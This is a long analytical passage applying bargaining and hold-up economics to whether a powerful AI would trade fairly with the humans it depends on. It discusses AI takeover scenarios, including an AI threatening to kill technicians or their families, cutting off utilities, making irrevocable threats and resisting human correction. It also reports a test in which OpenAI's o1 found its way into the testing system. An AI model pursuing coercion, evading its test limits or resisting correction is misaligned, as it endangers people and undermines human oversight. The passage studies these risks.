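Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments have risen fast in 2026, but he also wanted to see lower costs and easier repairs, which shipment counts don't measure. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. At 10 million a year, it would take a decade to make 100 million, though production would probably keep growing. If Samsung keeps to its timetable, robots will take over some of the repair work that Lee expected to need people, which would support Cotra's shorter estimate. The evidence so far makes Lee's twenty-year figure look too confident, but it doesn't establish Cotra's ten-year one.

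### How many people, and which ones

An AI may be able to do without most people long before it can do without everyone. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, an AI population that a thousand unskilled people keep running. The people would wear head cameras and take instructions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thought something like this would be possible in theory a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped nobody would put up with it.

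He put the number of workers in the tens of millions because mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces are scattered around the world. If a robot can do 99 per cent of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the last 1 per cent. Cotra imagined millions of robots doing nearly everything and only thousands of people filling the gaps. She guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people. Nobody has counted, and she would like researchers to map the whole chain and track how the number changes.

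Even the high figure, fifty million people, is only about 0.6 per cent of the world's population. If each of them needed nine others to feed, house, nurse and train them, the total would be 500 million, or about 6 per cent. So an AI could need tens of millions of people and still have no use for most of humanity, and its need for some people would not give it a reason to look after everyone.

The number of people an AI needs also affects how easily it could get their help by force or persuasion. Heninger's reply about enslavement relies on the AI needing a large and scattered group. If it needed tens of millions of people, many could refuse, hide or warn others. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people who were coerced or willingly sided with the AI could be enough for a takeover. An AI might therefore become dangerous well before it became self-sufficient,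 and a forecast of self-sufficiency alone would not show this.

Earpieces would also change which people the AI needs. Suppose the town's technicians trained for ten years, and only they can tell from the sound of a pump that a bearing is about to fail. The AI depends on their judgement as well as their manual work. Now suppose the AI learns to recognise the sound and can talk anyone through the repair. It still needs people to do the manual work, and would still lose 70 per cent of its output if everyone in the town refused to work. But any healthy adult can now do the job, and the AI can watch every step through the camera. If a technician refuses, the AI loses only the time it takes to put the earpiece on somebody else.

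## Judging whether a bargain would leave the suppliers better off

Suppose nobody in the town uses force, and the AI and the technicians negotiate over pay. The AI produces 100 units a year with their help and 30 without it. Before the AI arrived, the technicians earned 40 units a year from other employers, who would still take them back. If talks fail, the AI has 30 and the technicians have 40, so an agreement adds 30 to their combined total of 70. If they bargain equally well and split the extra 30 evenly, the AI ends up with 45 and the technicians with 55.

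Now suppose the AI has bought up the other employers and closed them, so the technicians get nothing if talks fail. Agreement is worth an extra 70, each side takes half, and the technicians end up with 35. They accept, because 35 is better than nothing, but they earned 40 before there was any AI. The AI needs them as much as it did before, and they bargain just as well, but they lose out because they have no other employer to go to. The AI gains 20 units a year from closing the other employers, so it would pay up to 20 a year to do it.

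### What a bargain guarantees

The even split follows from a rule that the mathematician John Nash derived in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He imagined two rational people who bargain equally well and know each other's preferences, and he set conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other available deal should be better for both of them. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Ruling out deals that they would not have chosen anyway should make no difference. Since the units for measuring each person's satisfaction are arbitrary, only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains:

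(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two people get from the deal. The disagreement point, d₁ and d₂, is what each would get if they failed to agree.

Nash's example is a swap between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's made-up scales, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Multiplying the two gains gives 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. Neither can end up worse off than before they met, because either can refuse and keep his own things. Nash said he was treating a simple case, in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The AI in the town does not fit this case, because it closed the other employers without asking the technicians.

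Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to bargainers who can threaten each other. Applying it then requires working out what would happen if talks failed, and Narahari's *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (2012) lists three ways to do this. We can use the most that each side could guarantee itself while the other did its utmost to hurt it, an outcome that circumstances make natural to expect, or the result of the threats each side would rationally make. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, by Abreu and Pearce, gives the third method a firmer basis and finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly.

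None of these methods accounts for how well off anyone was before the parties met, so people's disagreement point may be far below the pre-AI baseline.

### When both sides can gain

Mohseni builds a model to find out when people and an AI could both gain from dealing with each other. They divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

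u<sub>H</sub>(x) = 1 − e<sup>−sx</sup>

This rises with x, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. The number s measures how productive resources are when people use them. It was 1 before the AI and is higher afterwards, because people can use what the AI invents. Before the AI, people had all the resources, so their baseline b<sub>H</sub> is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63.

The AI's output depends on its share and on whether people are fit to help it:

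- κ(1 − x) if people get at least the share x̄
- θκ(1 − x) if they get less

Capability, κ, is the AI's output per unit of resources when it has people's help. The share x̄ is what it takes to keep people productive, including their food, housing and training. A different share, x<sub>h</sub>, would make them as well off as they were before the AI.

An AI that doesn't care about people compares two outcomes. If it keeps everything and does without help, it produces θκ. If it gives people a share x that is large enough to keep them productive, it produces κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ, while people gain only if x is more than x<sub>h</sub>. A share that satisfies both sides exists only if

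θ < 1 − max(x̄, x<sub>h</sub>)

Suppose the AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands (s = 5). People then need a share of 0.2 to be as well off as before. If they need only 0.1 to stay productive, the limit on θ is 0.8. At θ = 0.5, any human share between 0.2 and 0.5 benefits both sides. At θ = 0.9, the AI would give up at most 0.1, which is half of what people need to be as well off as before.

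The condition does not depend on the AI's capability κ. Doubling κ doubles what the AI can produce both with people and without them, so the share of output it has reason to give them does not change. An AI thousands of times more capable than people could still offer a deal that benefits both sides, provided that it could not do without them. The limit rises if people come to need less. At s = 20, a share of 0.05 would restore their baseline, and the limit would rise to 0.9.

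The sudden drop in output below x̄ is unrealistic, since output would fall gradually as workers became hungrier or less well trained. But a gradual decline would not raise the most the AI would give up, because it never gains by giving up more than the help is worth. Competition between AIs for the same technicians would not raise that limit either, and would only bid the human share up to 1 − θ. If the AI could get the same help from another crew, competition between the crews would lower the human share.

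### How much of the gain people keep

Even when a deal exists that would benefit both sides, they may agree on a different one. Mohseni uses two more numbers to predict which deal they reach. The first, the cost of conflict for people, is the fraction of their baseline they would lose if bargaining failed. The second, the AI's bargaining power, ranges from 0 to 1 and represents advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself. It determines how heavily the AI's gain counts in Nash's product. At 0.5 the two gains count equally.

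In the same example, with s = 5 and x̄ = 0.1, if conflict would cost people half their baseline of 0.63, their disagreement point is about 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer the smallest share that people would accept and that keeps them productive, which is 0.1. People agree because their payoff is then 0.39, which is more than 0.32 but less than their baseline. This happens even at θ = 0, when the AI would produce nothing without them.

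It takes a very lopsided bargain to push people that low while the AI depends on them completely. Applying Mohseni's formulas to the same example gives the point at which people fall below their baseline:

| AI's independence (θ) | Human shares that benefit both sides | People fall below their baseline if the AI's bargaining power exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.74 |
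| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | None | Any level |

With equal bargaining power and θ = 0.5, people would get a share of about 0.24 and a payoff of 0.70, so they would be better off than before the AI. The AI's dependence on people protects them here, but the protection weakens steadily long before θ reaches the limit.

If people would lose nothing in a conflict, their disagreement point would equal their baseline, and no bargain could leave them worse off. Much therefore depends on whether they can keep what they had. The AI could take it away without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials until they had little to fall back on.

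Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62.3 per cent of them, but people ended up above their baseline in only 36.8 per cent, and the AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. People came out ahead 99.6 per cent of the time when the cost of conflict for people, the AI's bargaining power and θ were all low, but only 4.1 per cent of the time when all three were high. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges that Mohseni chose, so they don't estimate how likely a good or bad future is, but they do show that dependence alone doesn't guarantee people a good bargain.

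### When the AI could do without people

At θ = 1, people add nothing to the AI's output, so every unit of resources they keep is a loss to the AI. It then has a reason to leave them anything only if they could damage it or if it cares about them.

In the example, the threat of damage could keep people above their baseline only if they could destroy more than 20 per cent of the AI's potential output, since that is the share they need. Suppose they can cut its output by at most 3 units, perhaps by burning down a substation. That is 30 per cent of its potential output if κ = 10, which is enough, but only 3 per cent if κ = 100. Mohseni does not count peace kept by such a threat as mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

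Mohseni measures care by the weight α that the AI puts on people's payoff, from 0 for an AI that doesn't care about them to 1 for one that cares about nothing else. It puts the remaining weight, 1 − α, on its own output. Restoring people's baseline costs the AI κx<sub>h</sub> units of output and gives people b<sub>H</sub>. The AI comes out ahead, by its own reckoning, only if αb<sub>H</sub> is larger than (1 − α)κx<sub>h</sub>. So the alignment required is at least

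κx<sub>h</sub> / (κx<sub>h</sub> + b<sub>H</sub>)

With x<sub>h</sub> = 0.2, the required alignment is about 0.76 at κ = 10 and 0.97 at κ = 100. If the AI has all the bargaining power, these figures rise to about 0.84 and 0.98. The requirement is even harder to meet if the AI cares about a measurable stand-in for people's welfare, such as their answers to a survey. If half the weight in that measure is on their real welfare and half is on something fixed, an alignment of 0.76 has the same effect as one of 0.61.

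The exact figures depend on the units in which we measure the two payoffs, so 0.76 has no meaning outside the example. The upward trend holds whatever the units, but it depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what that unit is worth to people at their baseline. An AI that wanted only to keep one data centre running smoothly would not fit the premise, because greater capability would not give it more uses for the town's land. Mohseni found that 42 per cent of the same 16,384 combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more with the premise, and none did without it.

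Economic growth could also make the assumption false. If people's productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, so that s = 50 when κ = 100, they need a share of only 0.02, and the required alignment returns to 0.76. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that such growth could continue forever, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts they need only so far.

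Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't spare people just because keeping them alive would take few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he calculates that the Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. Asking an AI that could capture all of that light to leave the Earth's share would be like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. Yudkowsky is right about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. But by Mohseni's formula, very little care would be enough. If people need only the Earth's share of sunlight and κ = 100, the required alignment is roughly one ten-millionth. It would be much higher if the AI had a use for the Earth itself.

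Yudkowsky cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model as evidence that AIs will have open-ended goals. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found another way into the testing system, started a new copy of the program and made that copy output the answer. Yudkowsky thinks that training an AI on ever harder problems will tend to produce this sort of persistence. The test shows that a model may go to unexpected lengths to finish a task, but not that it would want more resources afterwards. He makes a better argument on commercial grounds, which is that a company whose AI was content with one solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build a different one.

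Even an AI with a limited goal may need to care somewhat about people before it will accept their control. An AI that has all it wants has little reason to take people's food, but it has a reason to stop them from correcting it. Mohseni shows that if people value being able to correct the AI, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, then the AI must be more aligned to accept their control when correction works better. Suppose people put a fifth of the weight in their payoff on control, and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal in full. If full control gives people a 10 per cent chance of correcting the AI, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.33 to accept their control. If the chance is 50 per cent, it needs at least 0.71.

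### What comparative advantage proves

Economists have another reason to expect a good bargain. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to make. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with hamburgers and cat videos, which a person and an AI can make for the following amounts of energy:

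| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

Suppose an AI can make both hamburgers and videos with far less energy than a person can. The AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses to make one video, while the person could make only one. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

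The theory proves only that both are better off trading than leaving each other alone. The AI could do much better by taking the person's energy. The person uses 10,000 joules to make one video, and the AI could make 500 with the same energy. If they trade a hundred videos a day, the AI saves 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos. If it seized the million joules that the person uses, it could make 50,000. So if a failed attempt lost it only the trade, the AI would gain on average by trying whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand.

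Like Nash's first paper, the argument assumes that each side can refuse to deal and keep what it has. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) explains this by changing the economist David Ricardo's example of England and Portugal trading cloth and wine. In the changed version, the ruler of England conquers Portugal. The ruler still does best by having each country specialise in the good it gives up least to make, but whether the Portuguese benefit depends entirely on how the ruler wants to treat them. Horses were also unable to refuse, even though they had a comparative advantage in pulling things.

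The theory also assumes that the workers stay alive. As Yudkowsky notes, feeding a horse enough to keep it alive isn't always profitable. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows only that θ is below 1, meaning that people add something. At θ = 0.95, their help is worth 5 per cent of the AI's output. If they need 20 per cent to be as well off as before, the AI would not accept any deal that gave them that much.

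Noah Smith's case for well-paid human jobs, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), is more careful because it rests on a limited supply of computing. In an example from his 2026 repost of the essay, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer, so it makes sense to leave the medical work to the human. Smith thinks this would still hold if computing became cheaper, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable things for AI to do.

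Smith makes an exception for energy because the limit has to apply to AI and not to people. He thinks chips will remain the bottleneck for some time, because the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. He expects governments to step in before AI prices people out of food, and in the repost he recommends laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need. He also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and one of his worries is an AI that demands its own means of production. So his hopeful scenario includes the protections that keep people's disagreement point high. The technicians don't have these protections, because the AI in the town keeps its own profits and has bought up their other employers.

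People could also keep their jobs and earn much less. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, once AI can do any task with enough computing, a worker's wage settles at the cost of the computing needed to replace them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies that model to allow for the large amounts of computing that seeing, moving and handling objects may take. If computing stays scarce enough, people could keep essential physical jobs for a long time and continue to earn a share of the economy's income. The technicians' work with drives and pumps is this kind of job, so they may keep it longer than the town's accountants keep theirs.

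### Would an AI trade with people when people don't trade with ants?

Katja Grace argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or make a deal that the ants would keep. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing away other insects and checking walls for smoke, and people could not get most of this work by force. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. An AI can talk to people, so the barrier to trading with ants would not arise. Grace therefore thinks the ant comparison, a common reply to hopes of trade with AI, supports the opposite conclusion.

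Grace is right that a huge difference in power does not by itself rule out trade. She also concedes that the comparison with ants is weak in one respect, because ants can do things people can't, while an AI may eventually be able to do everything better than people can. That is Mohseni's condition again, with θ close to 1, and an AI that could build a better substitute for human workers would have no reason to hire them.

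Being able to communicate doesn't guarantee good terms either. People can tell a sheepdog what to do, and they reward it for obeying, but they also own it, decide whether it breeds and choose what it eats.

Grace's simplest example of a deal shows how little a bargain may guarantee. She writes that if people could tell ants to leave a house or die, both sides would gain, since the ants would live and nobody would have to spend effort killing them. Both would indeed gain compared with a fight, but if the ants were there before the house, they would still lose their nest.

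## Checking whether either side can be held up or held hostage

A fair agreement can break down once one side has spent money it can't get back. Suppose the AI in the town wants to build a cooling plant that only the local crew knows how to run. The plant would cost 60 units and yield 100 with the crew, but nothing without it. The crew has no other work, so the plant would make the two sides 40 units better off in total.

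But the AI has to build the plant before the crew can run it. By then the 60 is already spent, and the crew can ask for a new deal. If talks fail, the plant stands idle and neither side gets anything, so two equally good bargainers would split the 100 evenly. The AI would have spent 60 to get back 50. If it expects this, it won't build, and both sides will miss out on the 40 units. The crew's strong position hurts them too, because they would gladly have worked for 20 but can't guarantee that they won't ask for 50 later.

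Now suppose a second, less skilled crew moves to the town, and the AI could secure 40 from the plant by hiring them. Agreement with the first crew is then worth an extra 60. The AI gets its 40 plus half of the 60, which makes 70, so it builds. The first crew gets 30, when it would have had nothing without a rival. Even if the second crew could secure the AI only 20, the AI would get 60 and break even. Any skill beyond that only moves money from the first crew to the AI. This complicates the hope that people will do well as long as they remain indispensable, because an AI won't want to invest if an indispensable partner can demand too much afterwards.

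### How hold-up works

Economists call the crew's demand hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains it with the example of a printing press. A publisher rents the press for $5,500 a day. The owner spends $1,500 a day running the press and $4,000 a day paying for it, and so just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore claim that business is bad and cut the rent almost to $3,500, and the owner will still do better by accepting. If there were no other customer nearby, the publisher could cut the rent to about $2,500, because the owner could earn only $1,000 a day after running costs by moving the press elsewhere.

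The owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that has to come out tomorrow can't wait for another press, so the owner might invent a breakdown and ask for more money. Competition before the installation doesn't prevent either trick. The publisher may have had dozens of presses to choose from, just as the AI may have had dozens of towns, but afterward each side has only one convenient partner.

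Fear of hold-up causes waste even when no hold-up happens. Klein and colleagues expect firms to keep standby equipment, hold larger stocks and avoid specialised investments that would lock them in. The AI in the town might choose a clumsier cooling system that any plumber could repair. The risk of hold-up therefore gives it a reason to depend less on the crew, even if they have never asked for more money.

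Workers have an especially strong position when the work can't wait. In another of their examples, a farmer has spent $300,000 on a peach crop that is worth $400,000 and will cost $50,000 to pick and transport. If the pickers form a union that can keep out other workers, they can demand $390,000 at harvest time, and the farmer would still do slightly better by paying than by letting the fruit rot. But the union can do this only once, because the farmer won't plant for them again.

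Technicians can be held up too. Suppose one of them could spend 30 units learning to mend the AI's unusual pumps, and her new skill would add 50 to its output. No other employer has such pumps, so an even split after the training would pay her 25, which is less than she spent, and she would be better off not learning. Klein and colleagues see unions as one solution. A union can threaten a strike if the employer breaks its word, and it will still be there after any single worker has retired.

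A whole society could end up in the technician's position if it built its businesses around one AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goal that designers give an AI to a contract with gaps in it. When designers discover a mistake, they want to renegotiate, and the original goal sets the terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may have to "buy out" an AI capable of resisting the change by giving it a reason to accept the new goal. The researchers call this speculative because nobody knows how such systems would develop.

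### Contracts and ownership as remedies

The AI and the crew could agree on a price before construction starts. If the crew signed up to work for 20, each side would come out 20 ahead. But no contract covers everything. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, bases his account of economic organisation on the assumptions that people have limited foresight and will take advantage of one another when it benefits them. An AI might foresee far more than a lawyer could, but the crew would still have to understand the AI's contract, and somebody would have to enforce it against the AI.

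If no court can enforce the crew's promise, the prospect of future business may. The crew would gain 30 by breaking their promise and taking 50 instead of 20. They will keep it if they expect to earn more than 30 from later plants that the AI would build elsewhere if they broke it. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, points out that this works only within limits. If the plant suddenly became worth 500, the crew might gain more by breaking the promise than they would lose in future business.

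A contract meant to prevent one kind of hold-up can also make another possible. In Klein's example, General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy all its closed metal car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, so that Fisher could invest in specialised machines without fear of losing its customer. A formula set the price at Fisher's costs, excluding capital, plus 17.6 per cent. Demand for closed bodies then rose sharply, and by 1924 they accounted for more than 65 per cent of General Motors' production. According to Klein, Fisher used more labour than it needed and refused to put its plants next to General Motors' own, because the formula added a profit to every dollar Fisher spent on wages and transport. General Motors bought the whole company in 1926.

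The economist Ronald Coase, whose work Klein built on, rejected this explanation. Coase thought that long contracts and the need for future business usually keep firms honest, and in 2000 he reviewed the history and concluded that the hold-up had never happened. The Fisher story is therefore weak evidence that hold-up drives firms to merge, although it shows how a fixed formula could go wrong.

Buying the partner outright has its own drawback. Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) defines ownership as the right to decide everything about an asset that no contract has settled. If a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run that the contract doesn't mention, whoever owns the press decides. A publisher that buys the press gains this right, but the printer loses it, along with some of the reward for running the press well. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm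 should buy another only if control improves the buyer's management more than losing control harms the seller's.

In the town, the crew might own a detailed record of every fault they have found. They have a good reason to keep it up to date, because it is valuable to the AI and they can take it with them. If the AI bought the record, the crew could no longer use it to bargain, but they might stop writing down what they learned.

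Sociologists arrived at similar remedies by studying power. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built on Emerson's analysis in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding work of resource dependence theory. They too expected organisations to buy important suppliers, win them over or depend on them less.

Some patterns of ownership fit both the sociologists' theory and the economists'. Klein and colleagues report that newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, since books are less urgent and can be printed anywhere in the country. They also cite research showing that oil companies' shares in a pipeline closely matched how much crude oil they produced. Natural gas pipelines often had independent owners, perhaps because price regulation left less room for hold-up.

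Klein and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their theory, and the broader tests of resource dependence that Davis and Cobb reviewed had mixed results. It is also hard to tell from a merger why the buyer wanted it. A firm that wants only to avoid wasteful disputes should stop buying once the disputes end, while one that wants power over its suppliers has reason to continue. This difference would matter a great deal for an AI with suppliers all over the world.

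### Skills that nobody can buy

A company can own a stamping machine, but not the skill of the person who runs it. When General Motors bought Fisher Body, the Fisher brothers became its employees, and Klein notes that they could still have threatened to withhold what they knew. He argues that General Motors gained an organisation whose knowledge was spread over many people. A few key employees can leave together, but the brothers could hardly have taken the entire workforce with them.

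By the same logic, the AI in the town would be safer with a hundred technicians who each know a little than with three who know everything. It would also have a reason to stop the hundred from organising, because a union would let them act as one supplier again.

A buyer that can't own people may try to make it harder for them to leave. Klein mentions a clause in entertainment contracts that gives the employer the right to match any rival's offer. A performer who wants a raise then has to threaten to stop working altogether, which is harder to believe than a threat to work for someone else. The AI could similarly offer technicians cheap houses that they lose when they resign, or pensions paid only to those who stay until they are sixty. It might present these as benefits, and the technicians might welcome them, but each would make leaving more expensive.

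According to Klein and colleagues, employers rely on contracts with workers, whom they might otherwise buy, because the law forbids slavery. That reason would not apply to an AI that no court could restrain. Even so, the AI couldn't own a skilled person the way it owns a pump, because a technician can hide what she knows, work slowly or miss a fault on purpose. She also has little reason to learn a skill if she expects the AI to take everything it earns her.

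### Exchanging hostages

When no court will enforce a promise, people can secure it by handing over something they would hate to lose. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. Both would welcome a promise of silence, but neither can make it binding. Schelling proposes that the victim confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has none to confess, commit one in front of the kidnapper.

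A hostage in this sense can be anything that one party values and another can destroy. In the cooling-plant example, the crew could deposit more than 30 units with somebody both sides trust, and lose the deposit if they broke their promise to work for 20. The AI would then build the plant. Klein and colleagues suggest a similar bond for the fruit pickers' union. But a crew without savings can't post a bond, and whoever holds it may be tempted to invent a breach and keep the money. A hostage therefore works best when it is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder.

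The AI could also give the technicians a hostage. It might let them hold the only keys to its reserve of chips. The chips are of little use to the technicians, but the AI would need them if its main stock failed. If the AI then cheated the technicians of their pay, they could destroy the reserve.

Another method is to divide a large promise into small ones. Schelling imagines two people who will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to go first, but they can take turns making small payments, so neither risks more than one instalment. An AI could build its plant in sections and pay the crew as each section came into use. This helps only if a part of the plant is useful without the rest.

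Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguishes commitments, which two parties make to safeguard their relationship, from threats, which one party makes to gain an advantage. He observes that both appear mainly alongside specialised, irreversible investments. The same object can serve either purpose. The AI can give the technicians the keys to its chips to make its promise more believable, but the technicians could also steal the keys and threaten to keep them unless they get double pay. The AI has to consider that risk before it offers the keys.

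### Whom an AI can afford to threaten

Suppose the town has 100 technicians and the AI needs 80 of them. It can credibly threaten to kill 20, because it would lose no output by doing so. The technicians would have good reason to doubt a threat to kill all 100, because carrying it out would shut down the AI's own data centre. Once the AI had killed 20, killing even one more would reduce its output, so in this respect its need for the technicians does protect them.

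The protection is weaker than it looks, because the AI can control all 100 technicians with a threat it could carry out against only 20, as long as they can't organise. It could announce that it will kill the first 20 who refuse to work. If everyone refused together, 80 would survive and the AI would have no labour. But each technician has to decide without knowing how many others will refuse, and nobody wants to be one of the first 20.

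The AI can also threaten people it doesn't need. A technician's parents do no repairs, so the AI would lose by harming them only if her grief or anger affected her work. Yet she may fear harm to them more than harm to herself. The AI's dependence on technicians may therefore put their families in more danger, because it makes the families useful as hostages.

Milder threats are often easier to believe. Schelling observes that a landlord can remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. The landlord acts early, while the harm is still small, and the tenants decide how long it continues. The AI could likewise turn off the water in one street for a day. It would lose a little work from technicians without water, but wouldn't have to destroy anything it needed.

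All of this assumes that the AI would decide whether to carry out a threat when the time came. Schelling showed that someone can sometimes gain by giving up that choice in advance. If a person visibly carries explosives that would go off in any struggle, attackers have reason to keep away, even though nobody would choose the explosion. If a threat works, the threatener never has to carry it out. So an AI that could irrevocably bind itself to kill all 100 technicians if they went on strike, and could prove this to them, might never have to kill anyone.

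In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people can't, for example by retraining themselves or by using tools that let others inspect how they will decide. His model describes two AIs bargaining and assumes that all their commitments are fully believable. Technicians who can't read the AI's code may not believe its commitments. They may also be better off not looking, since an agent gains little from a commitment that the other side never learns about. DiGiovanni's agents can close their information channels for this reason, but he warns that this is risky because the other side may try the same thing. If both sides then commit to incompatible demands, they end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

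A possible victim can also make a threat pointless by giving up the ability to comply. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which leaves robbers nothing to gain by threatening the staff. If the technicians could restart the main generator only with a code from another city, the AI would have less reason to threaten them, but more reason to threaten whoever had the code.

People face the same problem of credibility when they threaten an AI. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that makes paperclips and can either buy people's zinc or steal it. People will punish a theft only if the punishment would harm them less than the theft would. Suppose a town could cut the AI's power but would lose 25 units by doing so, because its hospital is on the same line. The town would do it to stop a theft of 30 units but not a theft of 10, so an AI that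 knew this could steal 10 again and again. Schelling advises matching small offences with small punishments. A threat to cut the power for ten minutes after each small theft is easier to believe than a threat of total shutdown after the fiftieth, and the first few cuts would show that the town was serious.

### Holding future output hostage

Thompson also considers an AI that is too powerful for anyone to punish and has only one chance to take what people have. People still have something to bargain with, because the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. People first decide whether to produce a large stock or only enough for themselves. The AI then steals, trades or leaves them alone. The numbers are illustrative, but their order follows Thompson's assumptions.

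| What the AI does | Its gain if people have a large stock | Its gain if people have only enough for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Steals | 100 | 10 |
| Trades | 60 | 60, but only after a delay |
| Leaves them alone | 30 | 30 |

If people have a large stock, the AI takes it. They know this, so they produce only enough for themselves. Stealing then brings the AI 10, which is less than it would get by spending its time on something else. But it can still pay in advance for zinc that people will mine later. Let E<sub>a</sub> be its gain from trade, I<sub>a</sub> its gain from leaving people alone, and β the value today of one unit received after the delay. Trading on credit is worth βE<sub>a</sub> to the AI, so it pays if

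β ≥ I<sub>a</sub>/E<sub>a</sub>

In the example, β has to be at least 30/60, or 0.5. If robots raised what the AI could get without people from 30 to 54, β would have to be at least 0.9, and if they raised it above 60, no amount of patience would be enough. People's threat to withhold future work is therefore effective only while the AI has no good substitute for that work.

The people in the model always deliver because cheating only makes them worse off. Thompson gives them the same benefit from the advance whether or not they do the work, and if they don't, the AI takes what little they have. The equal benefit is questionable, because mining is hard work and people who had already been paid might prefer to stay at home. They would deliver only if the effort they saved by cheating were worth less to them than what the AI would take. The model also fixes the price in advance, so people do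 as well by selling on credit to an all-powerful AI as they would in an ordinary market. But a single buyer with no competitors could offer them much less.

Thompson adapted the argument from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of trade in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages. The caravans controlled the supply of guns and could often have robbed the villagers. Drawing on reports by about 20 European travellers, Leeson found that villagers commonly did not gather the goods until a trader had paid, and that traders sometimes waited months or years for delivery. The villagers were paid in goods like alcohol and tobacco, which they used up before anyone could take them back.

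The debts also gave traders a reason to look after the villagers. A trader who had paid for next year's rubber would lose money if another caravan killed the people who were going to collect it. Leeson argues that credit turned the villagers from targets into assets, which their creditors would protect against other traders. But he adds that a caravan with no competitors could have paid the villagers barely more than they would have had by producing only for themselves.

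This method worked badly when the traders wanted slaves, because villagers could leave rubber in the forest but couldn't make themselves unavailable in the same way. Leeson found few mentions of such credit in the first half of the century and many in the second, after Angola's slave trade became illegal in 1836 and slavery itself in 1858. The timing fits his explanation, although a few travellers' reports can't rule out others. An AI that wants zinc is much like the rubber traders and may have to pay people before they will dig. But the AI in the town wants technicians to mend its pumps, so like the slave traders it needs the people themselves, and they are already there for it to seize.

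## Comparing the cost of paying people with the cost of forcing them

The AI in the town could seize its technicians, but it would gain only if force saved it more in costs than it lost in output. Suppose a free technician produces 100 units a year and earns 50, while a forced one produces 70 and costs 15 in food, housing and guards. With force, the AI loses 30 units of output but saves 35 in costs, so it gains 5. If the work needed more care and a forced technician produced only 60, the AI would do better to pay.

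The economist Evsey Domar wrote this comparison as a rule in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). An owner who cares only about profit will free a slave only if

P<sub>f</sub> − P<sub>s</sub> > W<sub>f</sub> − W<sub>s</sub>

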